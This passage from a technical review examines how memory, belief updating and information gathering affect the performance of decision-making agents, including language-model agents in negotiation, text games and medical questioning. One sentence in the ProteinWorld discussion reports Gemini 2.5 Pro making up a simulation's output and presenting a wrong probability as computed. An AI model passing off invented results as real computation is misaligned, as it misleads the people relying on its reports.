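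The value of memory is the difference between what the best policy earns with perfect memory and what the best policy earns without memory. In the three-step tiger problem, the best policy earns −3 without memory, 2.72 with perfect memory, and 30 with full information, so memory adds 5.72. Using full information as the ceiling would give 33 instead, and could show a gap even where memory is useless. For example, if growls came from the tiger's side only half the time, remembering them would not help, but an agent that could see the tiger would still earn 30.

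In the game Battleship, the same three levels are seeing only whether the last shot hit, seeing a grid of all past hits and misses, and seeing the ships themselves. An agent that sees only its last result but learns to remember earlier ones should be able to play as well as an agent given the grid, but often can't play as well as one that sees the ships.

Tao and colleagues also found that some apparent memory gains had other causes. In simulated walking tasks, recurrent networks, which carry information from step to step, sometimes beat memoryless networks even though only the memoryless ones saw the full state. Memory can't provide more information than the full state, so another difference between the networks must explain the result. Wider networks and more parallel simulations also generally improved scores, so the researchers fix such settings for each task in their benchmark, POBAX.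 Across 30 runs per task, three memory-learning methods scored between the floor and the ceiling.

### What a limited memory costs

To find how much of an agent's regret comes from a limited memory, a researcher can compare it with the best policy under the same limit. For the four-step tiger problem, the best expected totals are:

| What the agent can remember | Best expected total |
|---|---|
| Every growl | 2.42 |
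| How many more growls one side has than the other | 2.42 |
| The last two growls | 1.72 |
| The latest growl | −4 |

The two-growl limit lowers the expected reward by 0.70. This is the loss of 5.5 from the opening example multiplied by 0.1275, the probability that the first growl comes from the opposite side to the two later ones. When the growls are left, left, right, forgetting the first causes a larger belief error but loses no reward, because listening is still the best last step. If an agent with this limit earns 1.00, its regret is 1.42, of which 0.70 comes from the limit and 0.72 from something else. An agent that earns 1.72 has no fault apart from the limit. It is right to open a door when it remembers two growls on the left, because the growl it has forgotten was probably on the left as well.

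The second row of the table shows that a running count does better than a record of the last two growls, so what an agent remembers can matter more than how much it remembers.

Few larger tasks allow such exact calculations. Kim (2026), in *Finite Memory Belief Approximation for Optimal Control*, derives a general limit by comparing the correct belief with one computed from only the last H steps. The main assumption is that the starting belief gradually stops mattering. If two Bayes filters start from different beliefs and receive the same actions and observations, the expected distance between them must shrink at a rate of ρ per step, where ρ is below 1. The distance used, called Wasserstein-2, depends on both how much probability differs and how far apart the states are. The assumption implies

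expected belief error ≤ C × ρᴴ

where C is a constant. With ρ = 0.9, for example, 22 more steps of memory make this limit about ten times smaller. If actions and the average squared size of the state are also bounded, and costs vary smoothly with the state, then

error in calculated cost ≤ K ÷ (1 − γ) × belief error

where K is another constant and γ is the discount factor. Kim tested both relationships in a simulation where a controller pushes an object along a line and observes only its position. Over 50 runs of 1,000 steps, with memories of 0 to 100 steps, the belief error fell roughly exponentially as memory grew, and the cost error fell in proportion.

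However, the controller in this comparison always acts on the correct belief, and only the calculation of its costs uses the shorter memory. The result therefore gives no upper limit on the reward an agent loses by acting on a short memory. Kim has a theorem for that case, but its proof is wrong because it replaces a subtracted cost with a larger one and assumes that this increases the difference.

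The main assumption also fails in some tasks, including the T-shaped maze. Nothing in the corridor gives information about the cue, so two filters that start with different beliefs about the correct turn never converge. If the cue appeared more than 1,000 steps ago, a memory of the last 1,000 steps is no better than a memory of one step.

Kim also shows that remembering observations without actions isn't always enough. In the tiger problem, opening a door resets the problem, so an agent that remembers two growls but forgets that it opened a door between them will wrongly combine them.

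### Removing parts of language model agents' memories

Several language model agents introduced in 2026 replace some or all of their growing history with a compact belief or summary. Their designers run ablations, removing or changing one part and measuring the effect on success rates or answer scores rather than on regret.

Kausik, Swaminathan and Kallus (2026), in *The Context Gathering Decision Process*, come closest to the comparison of full history with a summary. They ran existing agent designs with GPT-4o-mini in their normal form, then with their memory wiped at every step, and then with a belief state in place of the wiped memory. The belief state lists established facts and open questions. These are some of the scores, out of 100:

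| Agent design and task | Normal memory | Memory wiped | Belief state as plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, questions that combine several facts | 29.6 | 12.2 | 36.8 |
| IRCoT, questions about code | 27.3 | 31.7 | 34.6 |
| MemGPT, questions about long conversations | 57.2 | 56.5 | 62.5 |
| MemGPT, questions about code | 48.9 | 43.6 | 47.7 |

Wiping the memory shows how much an agent depends on its record. ReAct depended on it heavily, and MemGPT hardly used its memory of conversations. IRCoT did better on code without its record, which suggests that the record distracted it more than it helped. The last row is one of a few cases where the agent scored slightly lower with the belief state than with its normal memory.

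The gains from the belief state come partly from an additional model call that extracts facts from each observation, not only from compression. A fairer control would make the same call but leave the full history in place. The comparison between plain-text and structured-list belief states is cleaner, since both use the additional call. Plain text usually scored higher, for example 36.8 to 30.1 for ReAct in the first row. Kausik and colleagues found that the structured version often recorded "no evidence" for open questions, even ones the agent could have answered.

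Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-BRACE*, train one model to write a belief and another to act on it in text adventure games. The belief is a set of claims, each with one of seven labels from "confirmed" to "unknown". Average success rates over three kinds of game were:

| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Two certainty labels instead of seven | 68.3% | 65.3% |
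| Belief model frozen, only the acting model trained | 51.3% | 56.7% |
| Belief model frozen and writing only a summary | 39.4% | 45.3% |
| One trained model with the full history | 58.3% | 74.0% |

Singh and colleagues compare the summary version with the complete system and find a difference of about 34 percentage points for each model, but that difference also includes the effect of training the belief model. The two frozen versions differ by 11 to 12 points, which is a better estimate of the value of labelled claims over a plain summary. The second row isolates the effect of finer degrees of certainty, which added 4.5 points for one model and 14 for the other.

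The comparison with full history doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because the agents differ in several ways. The full-history agent's prompt grows until it exceeds the model's limit, while Agent-BRACE's prompt stays nearly the same length. Agent-BRACE also has a second model, trained on examples from GPT-5.4 mini. In the cooking game, Qwen3-4B did better with the full history, at 75.5% compared with 69.0%.

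*Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory that stores several possible conclusions about each fact, each with a confidence score. New evidence of strength Δ raises a score from p to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), up to a maximum of 0.99, and evidence for a rival conclusion resets it to 0.25. Suppose each growl in the tiger problem has a strength of 0.85. After one growl from the right and then two from the left, the score for "left" is 1 − 0.15² = 0.978. An agent that treated this score as a probability would open a door and lose 5.5, like the agent that forgot the first growl. Liao and colleagues state that the scores are not calibrated probabilities.

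With Qwen3-Next-80B, storing only one conclusion per fact reduced the system's success rate in simulated household tasks from 59.9% to 28.7%. But Mem0, an existing system that also stores single conclusions, reached 39.8%, so the single-conclusion version probably lost something besides its record of uncertainty. In a more direct test, which planted false conclusions in memory and then supplied new evidence, the full system corrected nearly twice as many of them as a single-conclusion memory did. In unfamiliar rooms, the success rate was higher with half of the stored experience (61.2%) than with all of it (53.8%).

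The fourth design, *PABU* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), keeps an estimate of the agent's progress and a selection of past actions and observations. With Llama-3.2-1B, the success rate in the same kind of household tasks rose from 48.5% for a basic full-history agent to 90.0% for the complete design. Most of the gain came from training on better-chosen actions, which raised success to 84.5% while the agent still used the full history. Changing the form of the memory added the last 5.5 points and halved the amount of text the model had to read.

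Jiang and colleagues also trained separate models without past observations, past actions or the list of available actions. The household tasks required a record of past actions but not necessarily of past observations. The reverse was true in a crafting game, where the agent follows recipes, and the word-guessing game Wordle required both.

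## Giving the agent the correct belief and measuring the gain

An agent that receives a correct summary of the growls still has to work out how likely the tiger is to be behind each door. In belief substitution, the researcher removes that step too by giving the agent the correct belief, then measures how its reward changes. Suppose two agents have each heard one growl, have one step left, and would both open the door more likely to be safe. The researcher tells them the probability that this door is safe, which is 0.85. The first agent now listens instead, and its expected reward rises by 5.5, so its mistake came from a wrong belief. The second still opens the door and gains nothing. Either it chooses badly even when it knows the odds, or it didn't use the probability it was given.

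Unlike the split into belief loss and action loss, this test doesn't depend on measuring the agent's own belief, but it only works if the agent adopts the belief it receives.

### Setting up the comparison

The full experiment has four versions, or arms:

| Arm | Information | Who chooses the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Base | The usual observations | The agent |
| Correct belief | The usual observations and the Bayesian posterior at each step | The agent |
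| Hidden state | The usual observations and the true state | The agent |
| Reference | The Bayesian posterior | An optimal policy |

Every arm uses the same episodes and the same random seeds, the numbers that fix a simulation's chance events. In the tiger problem, matching seeds put the tiger behind the same door and produce the same growls in the same order.

Matching the seeds removes much of the noise. If the agent opens the likelier door after one growl in both of the first two arms, its rewards are identical and the measured gain is zero. With separate seeds, the difference between two such episodes would have a standard deviation of about 56, ten times the regret of 5.5. When the correct belief makes the agent listen instead of opening a door, its reward is 11 lower in 85% of episodes and 99 higher in the other 15%. Even with matched seeds, it therefore takes about 1,500 episodes to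 bring the standard error of the average gain down to 1.

An agent given a better belief may act differently and then observe different things, even if its arm of the comparison uses the same seeds as the others. The researcher therefore has to recompute the posterior from what the agent has observed in that arm. For a language model that chooses scientific experiments, *From Prompts to Posteriors* computes one posterior from the experiments the model chose and another from those a Bayesian agent chose for itself. Only the first is suitable for belief substitution, because the second includes evidence the model never collected.

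The gain over a whole episode also includes the value of any better evidence the agent collects later. To measure the gain at a single decision, the researcher can hold the history fixed up to that point and supply the correct belief only for that decision.

### A negotiation with a fully specified opponent

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses these four arms to study haggling over a price. In its benchmark, TERMS-Bench, a language model buys or sells one item in at most ten rounds. The model earns the difference between the agreed price and its own reservation price, which is the worst price it can accept without making a loss. If there is no deal, it earns nothing. The hidden state is the other side's reservation price, urgency (from 0 to 1) and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive).

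The opponent in TERMS-Bench is a fixed program with random elements instead of a second language model, so a researcher can reproduce any episode from its seed. GPT-5.2 puts the program's decisions into words but can't change them. Unless the program accepts an offer or walks away, it moves its own price part of the way towards its reservation price:

new price = old price − λ × (old price − reservation price) + noise

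For a neutral opponent facing a model that has not recently conceded, λ is 0.12 + 0.28 × urgency. Ignoring noise, a seller with a reservation price of 50 and an urgency of 0.5 would lower its price from 80 to about 72, and so would a seller with a reservation price of 59 and an urgency of 0.9. Because the researchers know the program's rules, they can calculate how likely each observed price and decision is for each possible hidden state. The Bayes filter uses these likelihoods to compute the correct belief, which in this example would leave both sellers as possibilities.

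Each of 13 models played 1,800 episodes, 100 for each combination of six kinds of opponent and three situations. A deal was possible in two of the situations, one of which had a more urgent opponent. In the third, no price was acceptable to both sides.

If U is average earnings, the gap between the reference and the model is

U(reference) − U(base)

= [U(correct belief) − U(base)] + [U(hidden state) − U(correct belief)] + [U(reference) − U(hidden state)]

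Zhang and colleagues call the three terms inference, uncertainty and control. Inference is the gain from replacing the model's own belief with the correct one. Uncertainty is the further gain from telling the model the hidden state. Control is the gap to the reference that remains once the model knows that state. The terms always add up to the total, but any of them can be negative.

They report these shares of the gap for four models. Each row adds up to 100%, which gives the entries marked "about".

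| Model | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | about −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | about 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | about 8% | 98% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models fail for different reasons. In their reading, GPT-4o-mini can't act well even when it knows the hidden state, while stronger models have trouble deciding what to do when the state is still uncertain.

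The percentages don't show how large the gaps are. Over the 1,800 episodes, GPT-4o-mini earned an average of 11.63 less than the reference, and Claude Opus 4.7 earned 3.90 less. One percent of Opus 4.7's gap is about 0.04, well below the 0.50 margin of error on its average earnings. A share of 1% is therefore best read as about zero, even though matched seeds reduce the error in comparisons between arms.

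### What the uncertainty term contains

According to the paper's appendices, the reference acts on the posterior, while the model in the third arm knows the hidden state, which no fair policy could know. This extra information increases the uncertainty term and reduces the control term by the same amount, so its effect cancels out of the sum.

The tiger problem shows how misleading this can be. Here are the expected rewards and the three terms for the two agents that open a door after one growl, one because it believes 0.95 and the other because it ignores the size of the penalty:

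| | Agent that believes 0.95 | Agent that ignores the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −6.5 | −6.5 |
| Correct belief | −1 | −6.5 |
| Hidden state | 10 | 10 |
| Reference | −1 | −1 |
| Inference | 5.5 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 11 | 16.5 |
| Control | −11 | −11 |

Both agents have a regret of 5.5. The first plays perfectly once its belief is correct, but its uncertainty term is still 200% of its regret. The second has a correct belief from the start and loses reward only because it chooses badly. Its shares are 0%, 300% and −200%, so a researcher who used the control term to detect bad choices would wrongly conclude that the agent's choices reduced its regret. Claude Opus 4.7's shares of 1%, 130% and −31% follow the same pattern, so its fault could lie entirely in how it acts on a correct but uncertain belief.

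A fairer split leaves out the third arm:

regret = [U(correct belief) − U(base)] + [U(reference) − U(correct belief)]

The second term is now all of the loss that remains after the model receives the correct belief. It is 99% of the gap for Claude Opus 4.7, 82% for both Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.6, and 106% for GPT-4o-mini. Because most of the gap remains for all four models, the contrast between strong models that struggle with uncertainty and a weak one that struggles with control largely disappears.

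One part of the paper calls the reference a "full-information oracle", which contradicts the appendices. If the reference did know the hidden state, the gap between it and an agent would include loss that no agent could avoid. The results fit the appendices better. The reference captured roughly 90% of the available surplus (the difference between the two sides' reservation prices), while GPT-5 captured 97% in a separate experiment where its prompt contained the hidden state. A well-computed policy with the same information should do at least as well as GPT-5.

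Rounding could also explain that difference. The reference uses only certain values of the opponent's reservation price to keep the calculation manageable. The appendix gives their spacing as 50, on a price scale that covers only 100 in the main experiment. But it also assumes about 300 possible hidden states, which would require about 20 reservation prices. If the spacing is 50, the reference is crude and the models' true regret could be larger than the reported gaps.

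The reference also has the advantage of using the program's equations, the kind of opponent it faces (one of six), and the labels for tone and bargaining posture that the models have to infer from messages. The posterior supplied to the models uses the same information. Some of the inference term may therefore come from facts that a model couldn't have worked out, rather than from its own mistakes.

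The separate experiment also shows how much easier the task becomes in the third arm. The researchers added information to the prompt in stages. These are the shares of the available surplus that the models captured when they saw the opponent's prices but not its messages:

| Information in the prompt | GPT-5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.558 | 0.201 |
| The program's equations | 0.610 | 0.165 |
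| Also the kind of opponent | 0.608 | 0.141 |
| Also its urgency and stance | 0.636 | 0.145 |
| Also its reservation price | 0.967 | 0.182 |

A model that knows the opponent's reservation price only has to offer the opponent slightly better terms than that, so Zhang and colleagues call the last row a "leakage" upper bound. They still attribute the remaining 80% of GPT-5's possible improvement to the difficulty of acting strategically under uncertainty. But part of that 80% is the value of knowing the reservation price, which no strategy can recover in full if the model isn't told the price.

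The finding about GPT-4o-mini is much stronger. Better inference alone could hardly have helped it, since it captured only 18% of the surplus even with the answer in its prompt and almost no error in its reported beliefs. It failed to reach a deal in about 41% of the episodes where one was possible, and when it did reach one, it took less than a third of the surplus.

### When the agent doesn't use the belief

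An agent with poor beliefs can still have a small inference term. Zhang and colleagues point out that correct information may have little value against some opponents, and that a model may not know how to use a posterior to set a better price.

The models' reported beliefs could have been more accurate. The researchers score stance probabilities by their squared error, scaled so that always giving each of the three stances a probability of one third scores 0.333. Claude Opus 4.7 did only slightly better, at 0.325. Its estimates of the opponent's reservation price were off by about 12 on average, while the range of prices acceptable to both sides was typically only about 25 wide. Scoring the correct posterior the same way would show how much of this error a perfect reasoner could have avoided.

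The form of the posterior may also have limited the gain. Models received a summary that gave an average and a 90% range for the reservation price, the probability of each urgency level and stance, and a measure of overall uncertainty. The summary left out how the hidden facts are related. In the example of the two sellers, a higher reservation price goes with greater urgency, but the summary would list the possible prices and urgency levels separately. As in Poupart and Boutilier's factory, ignoring such a relationship can be harmless for one decision but lead to a worse choice in another.

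Chattopadhayay and Halder designed tests that present a posterior to a language model in different ways, using the same seeds. One version shows only the most likely state, another shows the top three, and a third describes the full posterior in words instead of a table. In the tiger problem, the first version would look the same whether the most likely state had probability 0.85, when the agent should listen, or 0.970, when it should open a door.

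Two more arms would make a small gain easier to interpret. In one, the model receives its own reported belief in the same format as the correct one, much as Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 its own probability. Comparing this arm with the correct-belief arm isolates the effect of correcting the belief, since the added text is otherwise the same. In the other, the model receives a deliberately wrong belief. If its actions don't change, it probably isn't using the supplied belief, and we can learn little about the model's own belief from the inference term.

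Belief substitution can also lower an agent's reward when the agent isn't confused by the format. Suppose an agent underestimates the evidence from one growl, so its belief is 0.75, but it also has too low a threshold for opening a door, 0.80. The two faults cancel, and it correctly listens. Given the correct belief of 0.85, it opens the door and loses 5.5. GPT-4o-mini's inference term of −6% could reflect faults that cancel in this way, distraction by the additional text, or chance.

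Giving an agent the correct posterior compensates for missing observations as well as for errors in updating. The models in TERMS-Bench saw only the last six rounds of each negotiation, but the posterior was based on every round. This probably mattered little, since many negotiations were shorter than six rounds. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, averaged 4.4 rounds as a seller making the first offer. In longer tasks, a researcher could separate the two problems by supplying the missing observations first and then the posterior.

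### Why the order of repairs matters

Even when an agent adopts the correct belief perfectly, the gain depends on what else is still wrong with it. Consider an invented agent with faults in both its beliefs and its action rule, which selects an action given a belief. These are its average returns:

| | Own action rule | Correct action rule |
|---|---|---|
| Own belief | 2 | 3 |
| Correct belief | 3 | 10 |

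Correcting the belief first adds 1, and then correcting the action rule adds 7. In the opposite order, correcting the action rule adds 1 and correcting the belief adds 7. The total gain is 8 either way, but the gain attributed to each correction depends on the order, with the second always adding more.

The two main methods described so far correct the belief and the action rule in opposite orders. Belief substitution corrects the belief first, so it would assign 1 to belief and 7 to action. The split based on measured beliefs computes what the agent would earn by acting optimally on the belief it has, which amounts to correcting the action rule first, so it would find a belief loss of 7 and an action loss of 1. Both calculations are correct, so a low inference share in TERMS-Bench is compatible with a high belief loss.

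The tiger problem gives a more extreme example. An agent has heard two growls from behind the same door but forgotten one, so it believes the tiger is there with probability 0.85 instead of 0.970. It is also too cautious, and opens the other door only when this probability exceeds 0.98, although the correct threshold is 0.90. Correcting only the belief or only the threshold gains nothing, because the agent still listens. Correcting both makes it open the door, and gains 7.7.

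The results for GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini show the same effect on a larger scale. With no extra information, GPT-4o-mini's share of the surplus is 0.201. Adding all the hidden facts changes that share by −0.019, and then switching to GPT-5 adds 0.785. If the switch comes first, it adds 0.357, and the hidden facts then add 0.409. Switching models doesn't isolate a repair of the action rule, because GPT-5 may also infer more from the opponent's prices, but the results show how much the gain credited to each change can depend on the order.

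### Averaging the orders

A common remedy is to average each repair's gain over all possible orders. This average is called the Shapley value and comes from the theory of dividing a team's earnings among its members. In the invented example, each repair gets (1 + 7) ÷ 2 = 4, and the two credits add up to the total gain of 8. The work grows quickly with more components. Separate repairs to remembering, updating, gathering and choosing would have 24 possible orders and require testing 16 combinations of repaired and unrepaired parts.

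The average hides how the faults combine. The interaction is the gain from both repairs together minus the gains from each alone, here 8 − 1 − 1 = 6. Three agents can have the same Shapley values and need quite different treatment:

| No repair | Belief only | Action rule only | Both | Shapley value of each repair | Interaction | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 6 | One repair is nearly useless without the other |
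| 2 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 0 | Each repair gives half the gain |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 4 | −6 | Either repair gives most of the gain |

The last pattern can also occur in the tiger problem. Suppose that after one growl, an agent assigns probability 0.89 to the tiger being behind a particular door, and that it opens the other door whenever this probability exceeds 0.87. It then opens a door when it should listen again. Correcting either its belief to 0.85 or its threshold to 0.90 makes it listen, and correcting the other as well adds nothing.

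Reporting all four returns, or equivalently the starting return, the gain from each repair alone and the interaction, is more informative. A developer who can improve only the agent's beliefs needs the gain from that repair alone, which is 1 in the first row, 4 in the second and 7 in the third, while the Shapley value is 4 in all three. The benefit of revealing the hidden state should be reported separately, because it measures the value of extra information to the agent, not how much the agent could improve without it.

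TERMS-Bench provides the returns for the base arm, the correct-belief arm and the reference, but not the fourth return, which the reference policy would get if it acted on the model's own beliefs. The researchers already ask each model for its beliefs in every round, so they could estimate this return by having the reference policy choose the offers using the beliefs the model reports. However, the model gives its estimates of the reservation price and urgency as single numbers, so the researchers would have to assume how certain it is of them.

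Zhang and colleagues tested a partial repair of the action rule by automatically rewriting the bargaining advice in GPT-5's prompt, including how far to go with an opening offer and how quickly to concede. Over 1,800 test episodes, the model's average score rose from 0.674 to 0.776, which closed 38% of the gap to the reference. The model also earns full marks for leaving a negotiation when no deal is possible, so this score isn't comparable with the shares of surplus above. The new advice may have improved the model's beliefs too, because it included signs that a deal was impossible. Running the old and new prompts with and without the correct posterior would show whether better bargaining advice makes a correct belief more useful.

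## Separating poor information gathering from poor use of information

An agent can update its beliefs perfectly and still know too little because its observations were uninformative. Suppose the agent in the tiger problem can also listen at a hatch, for a reward of −1, where growls are equally likely to come from either side regardless of where the tiger is. An agent that spends three steps at the hatch correctly assigns each door a probability of 0.5 throughout, but it earns −3, while the best policy earns 2.72. Supplying the correct belief wouldn't help, since the agent already has it. The split based on measured beliefs would therefore count the whole regret of 5.72 as action loss. It would put the same label on the loss of an agent that judges the odds correctly but ignores the size of the penalty.

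### What one more growl is worth

The value of information is the amount by which an observation is expected to improve a later decision. If b is the agent's belief now and bₒ is its belief after observation o, then

value of information = Σₒ Pr(o | b) maxₐ Q(a, bₒ) − maxₐ Q(a, b)

where Q(a, b) is the expected reward of action a if the belief b is correct. The value is never negative, because the agent can always ignore what it observes. When only one observation is on offer, it is worth making if its value exceeds its cost.

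Suppose the agent has heard one growl, so p = 0.85, and has one final decision to make. Its best choice is to listen, which is worth −1, unless a second growl agrees with the first. That would happen with probability 0.745 and make opening a door worth 6.68. The second growl is therefore worth

0.745 × 6.68 + 0.255 × (−1) − (−1) = 5.72

At a price of 1, the agent gains 4.72 by listening before it acts. An agent that correctly holds a belief of 0.85 but declines to listen has chosen greedily instead of gathering more information.

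Researchers often rank observations by expected information gain instead, which is the expected fall in entropy. Entropy measures uncertainty and equals 1 bit when two states are equally likely. Ranking by information gain can give a different order from ranking by value. Starting from a belief of 0.5, the first growl reduces entropy by 0.39 bits, but its value is zero if the final decision comes next, because the agent would listen at either 0.5 or 0.85. The second growl reduces entropy by an expected 0.21 bits and is worth 5.72. Information gain suits tasks in which the aim is to identify the hidden state, but in other tasks an agent that maximises it may collect facts that don't affect any decision.

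### Two comparisons

To separate the two faults, a researcher can run a Bayes filter on the agent's own observations, and also run a Bayesian agent that chooses its own. The total gap then splits into

[Bayesian agent − filter on the agent's observations] + [filter on the agent's observations − agent]

The first bracket is the loss from gathering poorer evidence, and the second the loss from using that evidence badly. To measure both losses in units of reward, the researcher pairs the filter with the best final decision. Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025) make a similar split in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*. They divide the reward that language models miss in partly hidden environments into losses from exploration and losses from exploitation. Most of the models they tested explored poorly, though models with stronger reasoning tended to do better.

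The first bracket doesn't explain why the agent gathered poor evidence. Suppose an agent treats its hearing as 0.99 reliable when the true figure is 0.85. After one growl, it is 0.99 confident that it knows where the tiger is. It calculates that a second growl would add only 0.87 to its expected reward, less than the 1 point it would lose by listening, so it opens a door, with a true expected reward of −6.5. A filter given the same single growl would listen and earn −1, and a Bayesian agent would listen for the second growl and expect 3.72. The comparisons therefore assign 5.5 to poor use of evidence and 4.72 to poor gathering, even though the agent did what its belief implied and the same wrong belief about its hearing caused both losses.

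### Both comparisons on language models

*From Prompts to Posteriors*, published in October 2026, runs both comparisons in two tasks. In 20 Questions, a model tries to identify an animal by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions, with 40 animals as targets. Nobody can specify the correct probabilities for every animal and question, so the filter uses the model's own judgements of how well each animal fits each answer. The comparison therefore tests whether the model is consistent with its own judgements, not whether those judgements are accurate.

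The second task, ProteinWorld, has an exact answer. It consists of five invented worlds, each with eight protein classes and six experiments. In the simple version, an experiment reveals one attribute of an unknown protein, and the prompt states how that attribute is distributed in each class. The KL divergence between the model's belief and the filter's measures use of evidence. The measure of overall performance is how much more probability the Bayesian agent gives to the true answer than the model does.

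Without reasoning, all five open-weight models tested (Qwen-2.5-32B, Phi-4, two Gemma 4 models and Qwen-3.6-35B) soon diverged from the filter. In both tasks, the Bayesian agent's lead grew to more than 30 percentage points. The stronger models often ranked the classes correctly but gave them the wrong probabilities. In one example, Gemma-4-31B gave the most likely class a probability of 0.643 instead of the correct 0.967.

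With reasoning, the same model gave exactly 0.967. It matched the Bayesian agent throughout the simple ProteinWorld task, and in 20 Questions its updates were mostly consistent for up to 10 questions. In a harder version of ProteinWorld, where the posterior has no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed a simulation, but in one case it made up the simulation's output and assigned a probability of 0.847 to a class whose correct probability was 0.261. When it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and got 0.266.

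These results provide much more evidence about updating than about gathering, because the models had little control over which evidence they saw. In ProteinWorld, a program calculated the expected information gain of every experiment from the model's current belief and ran the best one. In 20 Questions, the model proposed up to 15 questions and a program picked among them. The Bayesian agent's lead therefore measures how much the model's belief errors reduce its performance, both directly and by leading the program to choose less useful experiments. The difference between the filter's results and the Bayesian agent's would isolate the second effect, but the paper doesn't report it. If no experiment is repeated, that difference disappears after the sixth experiment, because both have then seen all the evidence.

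A further test on 20 Questions did let the models choose their questions. It used the method of *BED-LLM* (2025), which addresses the problem that models' beliefs often contradict answers they have already received. The method asks the model only for candidate animals, candidate questions and small individual judgements, and calculates beliefs and information gains outside the model. Three reasoning models that did all of this in their own reasoning identified the animal about as often as when they used the method, and sometimes more often, so their questions were evidently no great handicap compared with those chosen by calculation. But this accuracy depends on both questioning and updating, so a strength in one could hide a weakness in the other.

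### How training can lock both faults in place

*On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* examines what happens to the two abilities when training rewards only the final result. In one task, the model estimates how much a user cares about each attribute of a set of items, by asking the user to compare two items on a few attributes. In the other, MediQ, it questions a simulated patient and chooses among possible answers to a medical question. The researchers score each ability separately:

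| Task | Action selection: was the question informative? | Belief tracking: did the belief improve? |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Whether each item beats the other on at least one chosen attribute | Change in similarity between the estimated and true preferences |
| MediQ | Number of new clinical facts the patient reveals | Change in the correct answer's lead over its strongest rival |

The first measure makes sense because a user who values every attribute will always prefer an item that is better on all of them, so asking which item they prefer reveals nothing. Qwen-2.5-7B's reward rose during training, but its belief tracking improved only a little, and its questions became no more informative and in some cases less informative.

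To find out why, the researchers replayed the same questions and answers through a stronger belief updater, either a set of hand-written rules or a more capable model. Episodes with more informative questions earned clearly more reward with the stronger updater, but this relationship was weak when the model did its own updating. Since the questions were the same in both cases, the model had been collecting useful evidence but using it poorly.

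The researchers also replaced every patient answer in MediQ with "Unknown". This lowered the model's accuracy from 41.25 to 30.50 before reinforcement learning, and from 61.00 to 55.50 after it. They conclude that training made the model less dependent on what patients told it. They also found that the trained model stuck more closely to its first judgement, with a consistency score of 92.8 compared with 78.7 before training.

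Training's benefit didn't depend on the patients' answers, since accuracy rose by 25 points without them and by 19.75 points with them. It is less clear that the model became worse at using answers, because a model that guesses better from the initial case notes leaves fewer mistakes for the answers to correct. Training halved the raw drop in accuracy when the answers were replaced, but the net gain from answers, as a share of the cases the model would otherwise have got wrong, fell only from 15% to 12%. The test also can't separate gathering from use, since replacing the answers lowers accuracy only slightly if the questions were pointless or if the model ignored the replies. The exact figures need some caution because the paper's main results give Qwen-2.5-7B a lower score after ordinary training, 50.50 instead of 61.00.

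### Why each weakness hides the other

The tiger problem gives a simple example of the proposed mechanism. Suppose an agent is 85% sure where the tiger is after hearing one growl, but ignores any second growl. Listening again then lowers its reward by 1 every time, so during training it learns not to. It then never hears a second growl, so it can't learn to use one. Both habits are faults, but correcting only one would not increase the agent's reward.

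The formal argument uses two quantities. Let I be the expected rise in the probability of the true state over an episode if the agent's own rule picked the questions but a Bayes filter did the updating. Let C be the expected total of all the rises in that probability under the agent's own updating. For a small training step of size η, and ignoring negligible terms,

improvement in I ≤ η × α × C

improvement in C ≤ η × (β₁ × I + β₂ × C)

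where α, β₁ and β₂ are positive constants that depend on the task. If I and C are both small, neither can improve quickly, so the agent remains stuck for at least some minimum number of steps. The researchers call this information self-locking.

The proof assumes that the hidden state stays fixed and that the same question always gets the same answer, which rules out the tiger's unreliable growls. It also assumes that the expected reward depends only on the final probability of the true state, and that harmful changes in belief are equally large whatever the agent asks. The most important assumption is that no single answer can improve the agent's belief by more than a fixed multiple of C, which comes close to assuming the first inequality. This assumption might fail for a model that uses most evidence poorly but can still use one very plain answer, such as a patient naming the disease. Training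 could then reward the question that produced that answer.

Their remedy, AREW, labels individual steps during training. A question gets +1 if it produces useful evidence and −1 if it doesn't, and a belief update gets +1 or −1 mainly according to whether it moves towards the truth. The method then shifts credit within each episode from the steps labelled −1 to those labelled +1, without changing the final reward. These are some of the test scores:

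| Model and task | Ordinary training | Questions labelled | Questions and updates labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, preferences (three attributes per question) | 18.33 | 32.00 | 80.33 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MediQ | 50.50 | 57.25 | 61.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, hard troubleshooting | 21.33 | 36.00 | 42.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, preferences (three attributes per question) | 11.00 | 73.00 | 77.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MediQ | 63.50 | 71.75 | 70.75 |

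AREW beat ordinary training in 27 of 28 comparisons. Labelling only the questions also improved Qwen's belief tracking, as the theory predicts, since better questions give the model more evidence to learn from. But in the first row, most of the gain came only when the updates were labelled too. For Llama on the same task, labelling the questions alone produced nearly all of the gain.

A robustness test suggests that gains of five or ten points in the table may be noise, though gains of 50 or 60 are hard to explain that way. The researchers flipped each label at random with increasing probability. At 50% the labels carry no information, so the paper's theory predicts no benefit, but Qwen still scored 30.3 on the preference task, compared with 18.3 for ordinary training. Scores also varied irregularly as more labels were flipped, rising from 40.0 with 10% flipped to 65.0 with 20%.

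### When errors compound until questions stop helping

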